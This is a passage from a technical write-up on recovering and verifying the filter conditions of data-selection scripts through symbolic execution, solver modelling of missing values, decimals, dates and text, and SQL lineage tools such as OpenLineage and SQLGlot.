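and inserts it wherever the program calls the function. Each call needs fresh variable names, because otherwise two calls with different inputs would share one v.

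Filters that use whole-column expressions don't have this problem. The line `joined[(joined.years >= 3) & (joined.score >= 70)]` contains no branch, so an analysis can translate the two comparisons and the `&` directly into a formula. In NumPy, the numerical library that pandas builds on, the function `where(test, a, b)` corresponds to the "if, otherwise" expressions that merging produces.

### Loops

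A loop's test is a branch that the program reaches on every iteration. If the loop goes through a fixed list of three columns, the analysis ends after three iterations. But if the applicants' file had a column of past jobs, separated by semicolons, and `keep` looped over them to add up the months, an entry could contain any number of jobs. There would be one path for one job, another for two, and so on without limit. King's example is a program that raises a number to a power by repeated multiplication, which has a separate path for every possible exponent.

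The usual solution is to limit the number of loop iterations. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a limit in *Symbolon* for code that reads TIFF image files. A 16-bit number in the file sets how often a loop runs, so the loop could run up to 65,535 times. Their test files are 300 bytes long and have room for at most 23 entries, so the researchers stop the loop at 23. For the applicants, a limit of ten jobs would be safe only if no row could list more. Otherwise the comparison with the description is a bounded check that leaves out rows with eleven or more jobs.

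Some loops can be summarised for any number of iterations. According to *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016), early methods could summarise only loops that add a fixed amount to a variable on each iteration. Later methods also handled branches inside the loop, but precisely summarising nested loops and irregular updates was still an open problem at the time. A loop invariant, if one can be found, also removes the need to limit the number of iterations.

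### Calls into compiled libraries

Much of NumPy and pandas is compiled code, so there are no Python statements for the analysis to follow. This isn't a problem for the line `joined.apply(keep, axis=1)`. The list of row operations already records that `apply` runs `keep` on each row, so the analysis executes `keep` alone. The difficulty arises when a row function itself calls a compiled routine:

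```python
def keep(r):
    return adjust(r.score) >= 70
```

Suppose `adjust` comes from a compiled library and corrects scores for the difficulty of the test. Someone could replace the call with a formula that gives the same results. That works for simple operations such as rounding or absolute values, but Li, Meng and Duck (2025) point out in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution* that modelling outside code by hand can take a lot of effort and rarely scales.

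The analysis can also leave the call in the formula as an *uninterpreted function*, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The condition is then adjust(score) ≥ 70. If the agent's description is "an adjusted score of at least 70", the two formulas are identical and the solver can prove them equal whatever `adjust` does. If the description is "a score of at least 70", the solver will return a witness such as score = 60 with adjust(60) = 80. The 80 did not come from running `adjust`, so the row doesn't establish a real difference until somebody runs `adjust(60)`. If the real result is 61, the analysis can add that fact and search again, but the solver may then return a similar witness with score = 59. The assumption that equal inputs give equal outputs fails for routines that depend on the time or on random numbers.

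The analysis could also run the call on one real value and use the result. Ball and Daniel, in *Deconstructing Dynamic Symbolic Execution*, give the example of a function that tests whether `unknown(x)` equals y, where `unknown` is a black box. If `unknown(5013)` returns 42, recording only "y = 42" would be wrong, because other values of x may give other results. The condition "x = 5013 ∧ y = 42" is correct but covers only one value of x. An analysis that handled `adjust` this way would learn about one score at a time.

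### Starting from a real row

Ball and Daniel's method runs the program on a real input while building the symbolic expressions. This is called *concolic* execution, from "concrete" and "symbolic". For the original `keep`, the first input could be the applicant with six years, a fourteen-month gap and a score of 78. Her run yields the tests years ≥ 3 and gap_months > 12 and the returned value score ≥ 85. The tool then reverses the second test and uses the solver to find a row with years ≥ 3 and gap_months ≤ 12, which takes path 3. Reversing the first test gives a row for path 1, so three runs cover the function.

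Purely symbolic execution starts without a concrete row and needs a model of everything the program touches, as *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) notes. A concolic tool can always fall back on a real value. It also relies less on the solver, according to *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), because a path that a real run has just taken is known to be possible.

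These advantages matter most to people who want test inputs. Someone who wants the whole condition has to check every place where the tool substitutes a real value, because the substitution narrows the path condition if the tool records it, as with x = 5013, and may make the condition wrong if the tool doesn't.

### CrossHair

CrossHair is a tool that executes Python functions symbolically with the solver Z3. According to CrossHair's *How Does It Work?*, it calls the function repeatedly with proxy objects, without analysing the program's text. These proxies behave like ordinary numbers or strings but contain Z3 expressions. Adding 1 to the proxy for x gives a proxy for x + 1, and comparing it with 0 gives a proxy for a truth value. At an `if`, Python calls the proxy's `__bool__` method to get an actual True or False. CrossHair's version of this method uses Z3 to check which answers are possible.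 If only one is possible, the method returns it. Otherwise it picks one at random and adds the choice to the path's constraints. CrossHair records its choices so that a later call can take the other branch.

The *Related Work* page of CrossHair's documentation calls it "essentially a concolic testing system", but CrossHair's values start out purely symbolic and become concrete only when the code needs an actual value. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that CrossHair requires type annotations on all of a function's arguments and treats types it can't handle as integers or strings. In `keep(r)`, the row `r` has no annotation, so someone would first have to rewrite the function to take, say, three integers.

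CrossHair 0.0.111, the newest release in the tool's *Changelog* as of October 2026, reduces branching on text. When a function compares part of a symbolic string with another string, CrossHair now branches once for the whole comparison instead of once per character. Zhu and colleagues describe the older behaviour in C programs, where a single string comparison makes the analysis fork at each position where a mismatch could occur. Regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, also cause fewer branches, because CrossHair no longer fixes its position in the string at each step of a match. It also makes about one solver call per branch, down from about two. These changes should help with filters that test job titles or postcodes.

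The same release fixed an error in how CrossHair compared certain arrays, which had led it to confirm false properties. The proxies imitate Python, and a mistake in the imitation can produce a wrong verdict. This is another reason to compare a recovered condition with the real function on real rows.

CrossHair's *Limitations* lists several restrictions that matter for filters. CrossHair analyses only functions defined at the top level of a file, so a `keep` defined inside another function must first be moved there. The code must also be deterministic, meaning that it does the same thing whenever it starts from the same values. Phil's *Handling Nondeterminism in CrossHair* (2022) describes a workaround in which the user tells CrossHair to skip a function and assume it can return any value. This is a weaker assumption than treating the function as uninterpreted, because two calls with the same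 input may return different results.

CrossHair also actually runs the code, using arguments it generates. It tries to block access to the disk and the network, but compiled modules can bypass the block. A row function that an agent wrote and nobody has read should therefore run on an isolated machine.

Even without these limits, CrossHair wouldn't print E. It searches for an input that makes the function raise an error or break a stated property, and reports that input. If the property is the agent's description, CrossHair might report years = 3, gap_months = 13, score = 70. Nobody could tell from this row that the rule begins after twelve months or that a score of 85 is enough. If CrossHair finds no such row, one may still exist, because the search may have stopped before it reached the right path. The `diffbehavior` command, which compares two functions, also works by finding examples.

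CrossHair does contain the parts needed to build E. A developer could save the constraints and the returned expression at the end of each call, before Z3 turns them into example values, then join the calls' conditions with "or" and check for leftover rows. If CrossHair had replaced a column with a fixed value during a call, that call's condition would be narrower.

### ESBMC's Python front end

ESBMC is a bounded model checker, a tool that unrolls loops up to a limit and encodes the program and a property to check as a formula for an SMT solver. *ESBMC-Python* (Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues, 2024) extends it to Python. The front end parses the program, infers types and adds them to the syntax tree, then translates the result into ESBMC's intermediate language and then into a formula. According to the survey *ESBMC* (2026), the front end rejects or overapproximates paths where a type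 stays ambiguous. Farias and colleagues used the tool to find a real fault in the Python specification of Ethereum's consensus protocol.

ESBMC translates the script instead of running it, so code nobody has read can't do any damage, but every feature of Python and its libraries needs a model. According to ESBMC's *Limitations*, many are missing. It models NumPy arrays as plain lists, without shapes or element types. The functions `np.sqrt` and `np.sin` return constant placeholders, so for a filter with the test `np.sqrt(r.score) >= 9`, the solver would receive a condition that doesn't depend on the score. According to ESBMC's documentation, these placeholders are unsuitable for numerical verification. The front end can create a date but not subtract one from another, so it couldn't analyse a script that calculates employment gaps from start and end dates.

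Either tool should be able to handle the original `keep`, which has three typed arguments and uses only comparisons and early returns. But ESBMC, too, reports whether a property holds and doesn't output the condition.

### Adding a language model

Strings, objects and library calls are common in real code, and solvers handle them less well than numbers. In *NEUROTESTGEN*, Zhang, Pham and colleagues (2026) sorted 7,406 paths from 14 Java projects and found that 19% depended only on numbers, while the rest involved objects, method calls or complicated string operations. The projects are general-purpose libraries, and filters on numeric columns probably have a larger share of paths that depend only on numbers. Still, researchers have tried to combine symbolic execution with language models because the other kinds of path are so common.

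Li and colleagues used a language model in place of the solver. They cut a program into pieces that each correspond to one path or a set of paths, and asked the model about them. One piece assumes x ≤ y and sets z to x × y, and the question is whether z is then always greater than y. GPT-4 correctly answered no, because x = 1 makes z equal to y. The pieces stay in the original programming language, so nobody has to translate library calls into logic. Li and colleagues describe language models as approximate oracles that sometimes give the wrong answer.

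Wang and colleagues gave 14 language models 509 paths through Python solutions to programming puzzles, averaging 103 branch statements each, and asked for an input that follows each path exactly. The best model, o4-mini, succeeded on 65.6%. On paths with more than fifty branches, accuracy was mostly below 40%. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Models may also do better on `keep`, where a path has at most two branches. Even so, a solver's answer that no such row exists is a proof for the formula it received, unlike the same answer from a language model. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (2025) tested GPT-4o as a substitute for KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool for C, and concluded that models weren't ready to replace it.

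Other systems keep the solver and use the language model for what the solver can't do. *Python Symbolic Execution with LLM-powered Code Generation* (2024) uses the model to translate Python path conditions, including those on lists, into code for Z3. Zhang and colleagues give the purely numerical paths to Z3 and the others to a language model, whose answers a second model checks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their tests covered 92.9% of lines, compared with 91.7% for an earlier system that used only the language model to satisfy path conditions. With the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 75.9% and 70.9%. Their tool skips the bodies of loops when it builds a path condition. That may be acceptable for generating tests, but it would introduce errors into a recovered filter condition, and it would be unclear whether the condition selected too many rows or too few.

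*Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) presents Gordian, a tool that has a language model write small helper programs for the solver. In one example, a program reaches a branch only if x is at least 2 in absolute value and s × c is negative, where s = sin(x) and c = cos(x). Solvers handle trigonometry poorly, so Gordian first treats s and c as free numbers, and the solver returns s = 10 and c = −1. No angle has those values, so a helper program written by the language model finds the closest one, about 1.67. That is below 2, so Gordian moves to the nearest permitted value, x = 2. There s is about 0.909 and c about −0.416, so the product is negative, and a normal run confirms that x = 2 reaches the branch. Across its benchmarks, Gordian covered 28.5% to 115.2% more code than the strongest conventional tools. It also used 91% to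 96% fewer tokens (the units of text that language models process) than systems that rely more heavily on language models.

Zhu and colleagues go further and let an agent rewrite the program before KLEE analyses it, even if this changes what the program does. On 32 real programs, KLEE's tests covered 3.69 times as many lines on average. A TIFF file begins with either "II" or "MM", depending on its byte order, and in one case the rewritten program considers only "II". This is harmless for testing, because they run the tests on the original program afterwards. But a condition recovered from the rewritten program would exclude every "MM" file.

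A test input is easy to check by running the original program, so a language model's mistakes waste little more than time in these systems. A witness row is just as easy to check. If a model suggests an applicant whom the description includes and `keep` should reject, one run of `keep` shows whether it does. But no number of runs can confirm the full condition. If a language model supplied any part of the formula, such as a translation into Z3 or a model of `adjust`, somebody still has to prove that the part matches the code or report the result as unproven.

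## Missing values, numbers and text in the recovered condition

The condition E, which symbolic execution recovered from `keep`, has the same columns and thresholds as the code, but it is correct only for applicants with no missing values. Decimals, dates and text can cause similar errors, because the same comparison can mean different things in Python, SQL and a solver's arithmetic.

### Missing values in `keep`

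When a number is missing from the file, `read_csv` by default puts *NaN* ("not a number") in its place. It does the same for entries such as "NA" and "n/a". In Python, any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number is false, so NaN < 3 is false and NaN ≥ 3 is false too. Here is what happens to four applicants:

| years | gap_months | score | `keep` | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing | 0 | 75 | keeps | drops |
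| 6 | missing | 75 | keeps | drops |
| 6 | missing | 90 | keeps | keeps |
| 6 | 0 | missing | drops | drops |

The first applicant gets past `r.years < 3` because the test is false for her, and nothing later in the function checks her experience. For the second, `r.gap_months > 12` is false, so `keep` applies the lower threshold of 70. Someone with a two-year career break therefore faces a lower threshold if they leave the field blank.

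E drops both of them because of a step that looked harmless. On the path where `r.years < 3` fails, the analysis knows that "years < 3" is false, and the derivation rewrote this as years ≥ 3. It rewrote the gap test in the same way. For ordinary numbers the two forms are equivalent, but for NaN they aren't. The formula has to keep the negations as they are in the code:

```text
E = NOT(years < 3) ∧ score ≥ 70 ∧ (NOT(gap_months > 12) ∨ score ≥ 85)
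```

The correction also reveals a second fault. The agent's description gives three years' experience as the minimum, but the script also keeps people whose experience isn't recorded. If the programmer had written `if not r.years >= 3` instead of `if r.years < 3`, the function would reject them.

### Three truth values in SQL

SQL marks a missing value as NULL, and a comparison with NULL is neither true nor false but unknown. PostgreSQL's *Logical Operators*, a page in the manual of a widely used database system, gives the rules for combining the three truth values. AND and OR work as usual when both inputs are known. The remaining cases, in either order, are:

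| Inputs | Joined with AND | Joined with OR |
|---|---|---|
| unknown and true | unknown | true |
| unknown and false | false | unknown |
| both unknown | unknown | unknown |

NOT swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. You can reconstruct a truth-table row with one unknown by replacing the unknown with true and then with false. If both give the same result, that is the answer. Otherwise, the answer is unknown.

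A `WHERE` clause keeps a row only if its condition is true. An applicant whose `gap_months` is missing therefore fails both `WHERE gap_months > 12` and `WHERE NOT (gap_months > 12)`. She also fails `WHERE gap_months > 12 OR gap_months <= 12`, which a solver using two-valued logic would simplify to "true".

So the corrected E is right for Python but would drop the first two applicants in the table if someone pasted it into a `WHERE` clause. A faithful SQL version of `keep` is:

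```sql
WHERE CASE WHEN years < 3 THEN FALSE
           WHEN gap_months > 12 THEN score >= 85
           ELSE score >= 70 END
```

`CASE` takes a branch only if its test is true, so an unknown test leads to the next branch, as a false test does in Python.

A NULL in a list can cause a more drastic error. Suppose a query excludes applicants from closed schools with `WHERE school_id NOT IN (SELECT school_id FROM closed_schools)`. The condition is true only if the applicant's code differs from every entry in the list. If one entry is NULL, the comparison with it is unknown, so the whole condition can be false or unknown but never true, and the query returns nobody. The pandas counterpart, `~applicants.school_id.isin(closed.school_id)`, still keeps everyone whose code isn't on the list. Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL* advises against allowing nulls in `NOT IN` lists.

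Check constraints, which are rules that a database enforces on its rows, treat unknown differently from `WHERE`. Modern SQL explains that they reject only what is false, so a row with a missing value can pass. An analysis that reads `CHECK (years >= 3)` in a table's definition can assume only that each person's years of experience are missing or at least 3, unless the column also forbids NULL.

### The same filter on NULL, NaN, None and NA

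Python and pandas have two more markers for missing values. `None` is Python's general-purpose marker for a missing value. `NA` is a newer pandas marker for columns with nullable types, and the pandas guide to missing data still calls its behaviour experimental. The table shows what happens to an applicant whose gap value is missing under a filter and its negation.

| Missing value | `gap_months > 12` | NOT (`gap_months > 12`) |
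|---|---|---|
| NULL in a SQL `WHERE` | drops | drops |
| NaN, in a pandas column or a row function | drops | keeps |
| NA in a pandas column | drops | drops |
| NA in an `if` in a row function | error | error |
| None in a row function | error | error |

Two rules in pandas' *Nullable Boolean data type* determine the results for NA in a column. The operators `&` and `|` use the same three-valued logic as SQL, and a filter treats any remaining NA as False, so it drops the row. A script can keep these rows by calling `fillna(True)` on the column of truth values before filtering. In a row function, Python raises an error when an `if` condition evaluates to NA.

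`None` rarely reaches a test on a numeric column because pandas treats it like NaN. According to the pandas 2.1 guide, one missing value turns a column of integers into floating-point numbers. A row function can still receive `None` from columns that hold arbitrary Python objects.

Because of these differences, a change to the line that loads the data can alter the selection. Consider this filter:

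```python
joined[~(joined.years < 3) & (joined.score >= 70)]
```

If `read_csv` loads the files with its default settings, the filter keeps people with missing experience and a good score. If the agent adds `dtype_backend="numpy_nullable"` to the call, the missing values become NA and the filter drops them. The analysis therefore needs each column's type as well as the filter's code.

`None == None` is true, but according to the pandas guide, comparing NaN, NA or NaT (the marker for a missing date) with itself does not give true. Programmers sometimes use this to remove rows with missing values, as in `joined[joined.years == joined.years]`. A solver that models years as an ordinary number would simplify the test to "true", and the recovered condition would no longer exclude those rows.

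Joins are another exception. In SQL, a NULL key matches nothing, so an inner join drops applicants without a school code. The pandas `merge`, however, matches missing keys with each other. If `schools.csv` has a row with an empty `school_id`, every applicant without a code matches that row and stays in the table. In this script, the join therefore keeps an applicant if their code appears in `schools.csv`, with a missing value counted as a code.

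### Modelling missing values for a solver

The solver must represent gap_months as a value that may be missing. If it represents gap_months as an ordinary number, it will treat NOT(gap_months > 12) as equivalent to gap_months ≤ 12.

In MagicPush, the tool that moves pandas filters closer to the input, Yan and colleagues represent each cell by two symbols, a value v and an indicator b that is true if the value is present. Two cells (v, b) and (v′, b′) are equal when

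b = b′ ∧ (b → v = v′)

where → means "if ..., then". The indicators must agree, and the values matter only if they are present. Applied to `keep`, this representation turns "years < 3" into "years is present and below 3". Its negation is "years is missing or at least 3", and the whole condition becomes:

```text
E =   (years missing ∨ years ≥ 3)
    ∧ (score present ∧ score ≥ 70)
    ∧ (gap_months missing ∨ gap_months ≤ 12 ∨ score ≥ 85)
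```

Every comparison now involves an ordinary number, so the solver can simplify it safely. A reader can also see at once what happens to incomplete applications.

The recovered condition must also account for scripts that replace missing values. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a script fills in missing revenue with price times quantity, then selects rows with revenue above 1,000. The recovered condition has one case for rows with a recorded revenue and another for rows without.

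Operations on two values need a rule for each combination of present and missing values. To find the larger of two values, MagicPush takes the maximum if both are present and the remaining value if only one is. This matches the `max` method of a pandas column, which skips missing values. Python's built-in `max` instead keeps its first argument unless a later one is larger, so `max(5, nan)` is 5 but `max(nan, 5)` is NaN. A model of a row function has to copy this behavior too.

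SeQLean, which proves that SQL queries are equivalent, wraps the type of a nullable column so that each value is either a number or nothing, but its filters return only true or false. Two truth values are enough for the final result of a `WHERE` clause, which drops a row whether the condition is false or unknown. Inside the clause, the difference matters because NOT turns false into true but leaves unknown as unknown. Gadgil and colleagues also delete the phrases `IS TRUE` and `IS NOT FALSE` from a query before parsing it. They argue that this changes nothing for the queries SeQLean accepts, but have not proved it as a theorem. In ordinary SQL, deleting `IS NOT FALSE` can change the result, because `WHERE (years >= 3) IS NOT FALSE` keeps people with missing experience, while `WHERE years >= 3` drops them.

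Since version 0.0.58, CrossHair, the tool that runs Python functions on symbols, has tried NaN and the infinities as inputs for floating-point arguments. It could therefore discover that `keep` accepts someone with no recorded experience, but only if the arguments are of type `float`. An integer can't be NaN, so CrossHair would miss the problem in a version of `keep` with three integer arguments.

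A few runs of the real function can test whichever model the analysis uses. Three columns give eight combinations of missing and present values. For each combination, the solver can supply one row that the formula keeps and one that it drops, where such rows exist. `keep` should give the same result as the formula for all of these rows.

### Decimals

Computers usually store decimals as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits. The stored value of 0.1 is slightly more than a tenth, and the stored value of 0.3 is slightly less than three tenths. In Python, `0.1 * 3` gives 0.30000000000000004, so `0.1 * 3 > 0.3` is true.

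Suppose the applicants' file also had a monthly absence rate, and `keep` began with this test:

```python
if r.absence_rate * 3 > 0.3:
    return False
```

The agent describes the script's condition as "an absence rate of at most 10%". This description is correct in exact arithmetic, and a solver that models the rate as an exact number will prove it. But the script rejects an applicant whose rate is exactly 0.1. Running the script on witness rows can expose a false witness, but here the solver returns no witness, so the false proof would go unnoticed.

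SeQLean models a `FLOAT` column with exact fractions so that arithmetic "remains exact and provable", in Gadgil and colleagues' words. This suits SQL's `DECIMAL` type, which stores decimal digits exactly, but a proof about a floating-point column may not hold for the borderline values. Yan and colleagues say that MagicPush accepts floating-point numbers, but don't specify whether Z3 receives them as exact or floating-point values.

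Some tools don't support decimals. One is VeriEQL, which uses a solver to compare SQL queries on tables up to a chosen size. When Gadgil and colleagues ran it for comparison, they had to declare decimal columns as integers, which they acknowledge changes the problem. For integers, "score > 84" and "score ≥ 85" are the same condition, but a score of 84.5 meets only the first.

Z3 can also model floating-point numbers as a computer stores them, including NaN. This is accurate but slow. CrossHair originally approximated floats with exact real numbers, and since version 0.0.72 it has occasionally used Z3's floating-point model instead. According to its changelog, this is often slow "or impossibly slow", especially when the code converts between integers and floats, and the recommended time limits are many minutes per path.

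A tool can still make mistakes with the accurate model. Python treats the floating-point numbers 0 and −0 as equal, but Z3 has two kinds of equality, and only one of them does the same. Until version 0.0.109, CrossHair used the wrong kind in some comparisons between integers and floats, so it reported a false counterexample.

The original `keep` avoids most of these problems, because it does no arithmetic and compares only with whole numbers that floating point can represent exactly. Exact numbers plus an indicator for missing values model such a function well. A script that multiplies rates or averages scores needs the floating-point model, or at least test runs on values at the boundary.

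### Whole numbers and dates

Conversions to whole numbers differ between languages. Python's `int(2.9)` drops the fraction and gives 2, while PostgreSQL's `CAST(2.9 AS INTEGER)` rounds to 3. If the minimum is three years, an applicant with 2.9 years fails in Python but passes in PostgreSQL. Division also differs. If a script calculates a gap in months as `gap_days / 30`, a gap of 365 days is about 12.2 months in Python and triggers the rule for long gaps. PostgreSQL drops the remainder when it divides one integer by another, so the gap is exactly 12 months and doesn't trigger the rule.

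Large integer codes can change when a missing value turns their column into floating point. Standard floating-point numbers can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³, which is about nine quadrillion, so two neighbouring sixteen-digit school codes can become the same number. `merge` could then match an applicant to the wrong school.

Dates often start as text, and `read_csv` leaves them as text unless the script specifies a conversion. Python compares text character by character, so the earlier date "15/01/2024" counts as greater than "01/06/2025". Converting the column first can introduce a different error. If the first entry is "03/04/2026", pandas by default reads it month first, as 4 March. If the file puts the day first, a later entry such as "15/04/2026" has no valid month, and pandas stops with an error. An agent may get past this by adding `errors="coerce"`, which replaces every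 unreadable date with NaT. If the script then calculates employment gaps from these dates, the gap is missing for people whose dates fall after the twelfth of the month, and `keep` applies the lower threshold to them.

Correctly converted dates are fairly easy for a solver to handle. Since version 0.0.107, CrossHair has represented a symbolic date as the number of days since 1 January of year 1, and it computes the year, month and day only if the program reads them. Comparing two dates or adding 365 days is then ordinary integer arithmetic.

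### Text and regular expressions

In Python, "MSc" and "msc" are different strings. In MySQL, another common database system, the filter `degree = 'msc'` matches both by default because the default settings ignore case and accents. Strings can also look the same without being equal. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows "É" to be written as a single character or as an "E" followed by a combining accent. Python treats the two as different, so a filter on the school name "École" may miss some applicants from that school.

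Converting all text to lower or upper case doesn't remove every difference, and it makes the condition harder to solve. It can also change the length of a string, since the upper-case form of the German "ß" is "SS". The standard language for SMT solvers has operations for joining strings, taking parts of them and measuring their length, but none for changing case. A tool has to supply the Unicode rules itself or leave the conversion as an uninterpreted function. With an uninterpreted function, the solver may produce a witness row based on a wrong lower-case form of "MSc".

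Regular expressions can be misleading even for people who read the code. Suppose an agent selects applicants who know the programming language C++:

```python
re.search("C++", r.skills)
```

In a regular expression, a plus sign means "one or more of the preceding character". Older versions of Python rejected the second plus in `C++`, but since Python 3.11 it has been valid and only affects how the search proceeds. The pattern matches any text with a capital C, so someone whose only listed skill is "Customer service" passes the filter. A faithful analysis has to use the rules of the Python version that ran the script.

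Solvers support regular expressions, but they test whether a whole string fits the pattern. For `re.search`, which looks for a match anywhere, the translation has to allow any text before and after the match. Unless the code sets the `re.ASCII` flag, `\d` in Python matches digits from every script that Unicode covers, including Arabic and Devanagari, so a formula that translates it as "0 to 9" is too narrow. Some Python patterns can't be translated at all, such as those that require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier one.

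CrossHair can handle ordinary matches between a symbolic string and a fixed pattern, but can do little if the pattern is unknown. Before version 0.0.108, it also mishandled the `re.ASCII` flag by excluding all non-ASCII characters from matches. For example, it found no match for "any character except a" in the text "×", although Python does. A condition recovered with one of these earlier versions could have wrongly excluded applicants with accented names.

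## What SQL lineage tools record about filters

An agent may filter data in SQL before any Python code runs. Many companies already have tools that analyse SQL queries to record *lineage*, meaning which source tables, columns or rows an output came from. Staff use these records to trace a wrong figure in a report or find out what a change to a column would affect. If the records also contained the filter conditions, nobody would need to recover them from the code.

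Here is the applicants selection in SQL, split between a query and a *view*, which is a stored query that other queries can use like a table:

```sql
CREATE VIEW current_applicants AS
SELECT * FROM applicants
WHERE gap_months IS NULL OR gap_months <= 12 OR score >= 85;

CREATE TABLE shortlist AS
SELECT c.*, postcode
FROM current_applicants c
JOIN schools s ON c.school_id = s.school_id
WHERE (years IS NULL OR years >= 3) AND score >= 70
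ORDER BY score DESC
LIMIT 50;
```

This selects the same people as the Python script, except that SQL doesn't match missing school codes with each other and may break ties for fiftieth place differently. The second statement on its own looks much like the agent's description. The rule on gaps is in the view, and the view's name doesn't indicate it.

### From query text to a lineage record

A lineage tool first parses the query into a syntax tree. Every database system has its own dialect of SQL, and if the tool uses the wrong one, parsing can fail and end the analysis. For example, the documentation of SQLLineage, an open-source Python tool, shows a statement that parses in the Spark dialect but not in the Hive dialect or as standard SQL.

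The tool then has to work out which table each column belongs to. `postcode` could come from the view or from `schools`, and `c.*` doesn't list any columns. To resolve both, the tool needs the *schema*, the list of columns in each table. Without it, SQLLineage leaves the asterisk in its output and gives no table for the ambiguous column. DataHub, a catalogue of an organisation's data, already stores the schemas, and its parser looks them up, according to DataHub's *SQL Lineage*.

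Next, the tool replaces each view with its definition. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) describes a tool that keeps a dictionary of view names and the queries behind them. When it meets a view it hasn't analysed, it puts the current query on a stack, analyses the view and then returns to the query. According to the paper, SQLLineage and the parser SQLGlot analyse files individually and can't find dependencies across queries. If the definition of `current_applicants` were in another file, a tool with this limitation would miss the rule on gaps.

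Finally, the tool traces each output column back to its sources. For example, `shortlist.score` comes from `current_applicants.score`, which comes from `applicants.score`. LineageX also keeps a list of "referenced" columns, which the query uses in a join or a `WHERE` clause. In one example from Zhang, Miao and Wang, a view selects website visits with `WHERE EXTRACT(YEAR FROM w.date) = 2022`. Their rules add `web.date` to the referenced columns, but the lineage doesn't include the year or show whether the date was part of a filter or a join.

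Lineage can have three levels of detail:

| Level | What it records for the shortlist |
|---|---|
| Table | `shortlist` comes from `applicants` and `schools` |
| Column | `shortlist.score` comes from `applicants.score`, and `gap_months` influenced the result |
| Row | this shortlisted person comes from one particular row of `applicants` and one of `schools` |

*Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (Lin and Yan, 2024) presents a method for row lineage, which identifies the input rows that produced an output row. This shows which applicants were accepted, but a rejected applicant has no output row to trace. None of the three entries contains the 12 or the 85.

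### Filters in the OpenLineage format

OpenLineage is an open standard for exchanging lineage records between tools. Its *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* defines four fields for the relation between an input column and the output: a type, a subtype, a free-text description, and a marker for whether the query obscured the value. The type is `DIRECT` if the output value derives from the column and `INDIRECT` if the column only influences the result. The indirect subtypes are `JOIN`, `GROUP_BY`, `FILTER`, `SORT`, `WINDOW` and `CONDITIONAL`.

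For the shortlist, a tool that looked inside the view would produce an entry like this:

```json
{
  "name": "applicants",
  "field": "gap_months",
  "transformations": [
    { "type": "INDIRECT", "subtype": "FILTER",
      "description": "", "masking": false }
  ]
}
```

The entry would be the same if the view required a gap of more than twelve months, so nobody can recover the condition from it. The query tests `score` against both 70 and 85, but the record would list `score` only as a filter and sort column.

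The cutoff at fifty has no subtype. OpenLineage's example query sorts deliveries by duration and keeps only the longest with `LIMIT 1`. Its lineage record labels two date columns as `SORT` but omits the limit and the sort direction.

A tool could write the test into the free-text description, but a program that reads the records can't count on finding it there. Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026), which introduces richer lineage in the query engine, includes an example query that keeps orders with `orderstatus = 'F'`. The description for that filter is the generic text "Source column used in a WHERE or HAVING predicate". An example in OpenLineage's proposal for a more general lineage format does put an expression, `sum()`, in the description.

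OpenLineage's documentation for version 1.53.0 includes a newer format, the *Lineage Dataset Facet*, which supersedes the column format for the relations it describes and is particularly suited to views. The example record, for a view called `active_customers`, gives the view's source table and the origin of its ID column, but not the condition that makes a customer active.

Some tools leave out filter columns. DataHub traces where the data in each output column came from, so for a query with `WHERE in_stock = true`, it records no link to `in_stock`. It does record `price` when a `CASE` expression turns prices into categories, because the output value depends on `price`.

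A list of filter columns, where a tool records one, can still expose an incomplete description. The agent mentions experience and score, but the record also labels `gap_months` as a filter. This shows that the description omitted a condition, but not what the condition was. The list wouldn't reveal a wrong threshold, because the column names would still match. A missing `FILTER` entry shows that a column wasn't used as a filter only if the tool records such columns and analysed every view.

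### Getting the condition from the syntax tree

The condition is still in the syntax tree from which the tool built the record. SQLGlot, the parser behind both LineageX and DataHub's lineage, gives access to that tree in Python:

```python
from sqlglot import parse_one, exp

tree = parse_one(shortlist_query)
print(tree.find(exp.Where).this.sql())
```

If `shortlist_query` holds the second statement, this prints the test on years and score. Four kinds of clause can contain a selection condition, and SQLGlot's tree can represent each of them. `ON` determines which rows match in a join, `WHERE` tests individual rows, and `HAVING` tests groups. `QUALIFY`, which only some dialects have, tests values computed across several rows, such as a person's rank within their school.

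To include the rule on gaps, the analysis replaces `current_applicants` with the view's definition and merges the two queries:

```sql
SELECT a.*, s.postcode
FROM applicants a
JOIN schools s ON a.school_id = s.school_id
WHERE (a.gap_months IS NULL OR a.gap_months <= 12 OR a.score >= 85)
  AND (a.years IS NULL OR a.years >= 3)
  AND a.score >= 70
ORDER BY a.score DESC
LIMIT 50
```

The `WHERE` clause is now the condition E that symbolic execution recovered from `keep`, with missing values included. Joining the two clauses with `AND` is correct because a row has to pass both. If a view combines two queries with `UNION`, their conditions need an `OR` instead.

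SQLGlot's optimizer can do part of this work. The documentation of sqlglot go, a port to another programming language, lists steps in the original optimizer that simplify conditions, merge subqueries and move filters towards the source tables. The documentation of sqlglot-rust, a library modelled on SQLGlot, describes similar steps, such as removing `WHERE TRUE` and moving a `WHERE` condition into a subquery or a join's `ON` clause. These steps are meant to make queries faster or simpler, but they also bring scattered conditions together.

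### Outer joins, subqueries and limits

A script that joined every `ON` and `WHERE` clause in the tree with `AND` would get the right condition for the shortlist but fail on many other queries.

One problem is the *outer join*. A `LEFT JOIN` keeps every row of the first table and fills in NULL where the second has no match:

```sql
SELECT a.*, s.postcode
FROM applicants a
LEFT JOIN schools s
  ON a.school_id = s.school_id AND s.postcode LIKE '75%'
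```

This query keeps all applicants, but those from schools outside the 75 postcode area get an empty postcode. If the postcode test were in a `WHERE` clause, the query would drop them. An analysis that treats the `ON` clause as a filter therefore recovers too narrow a condition.

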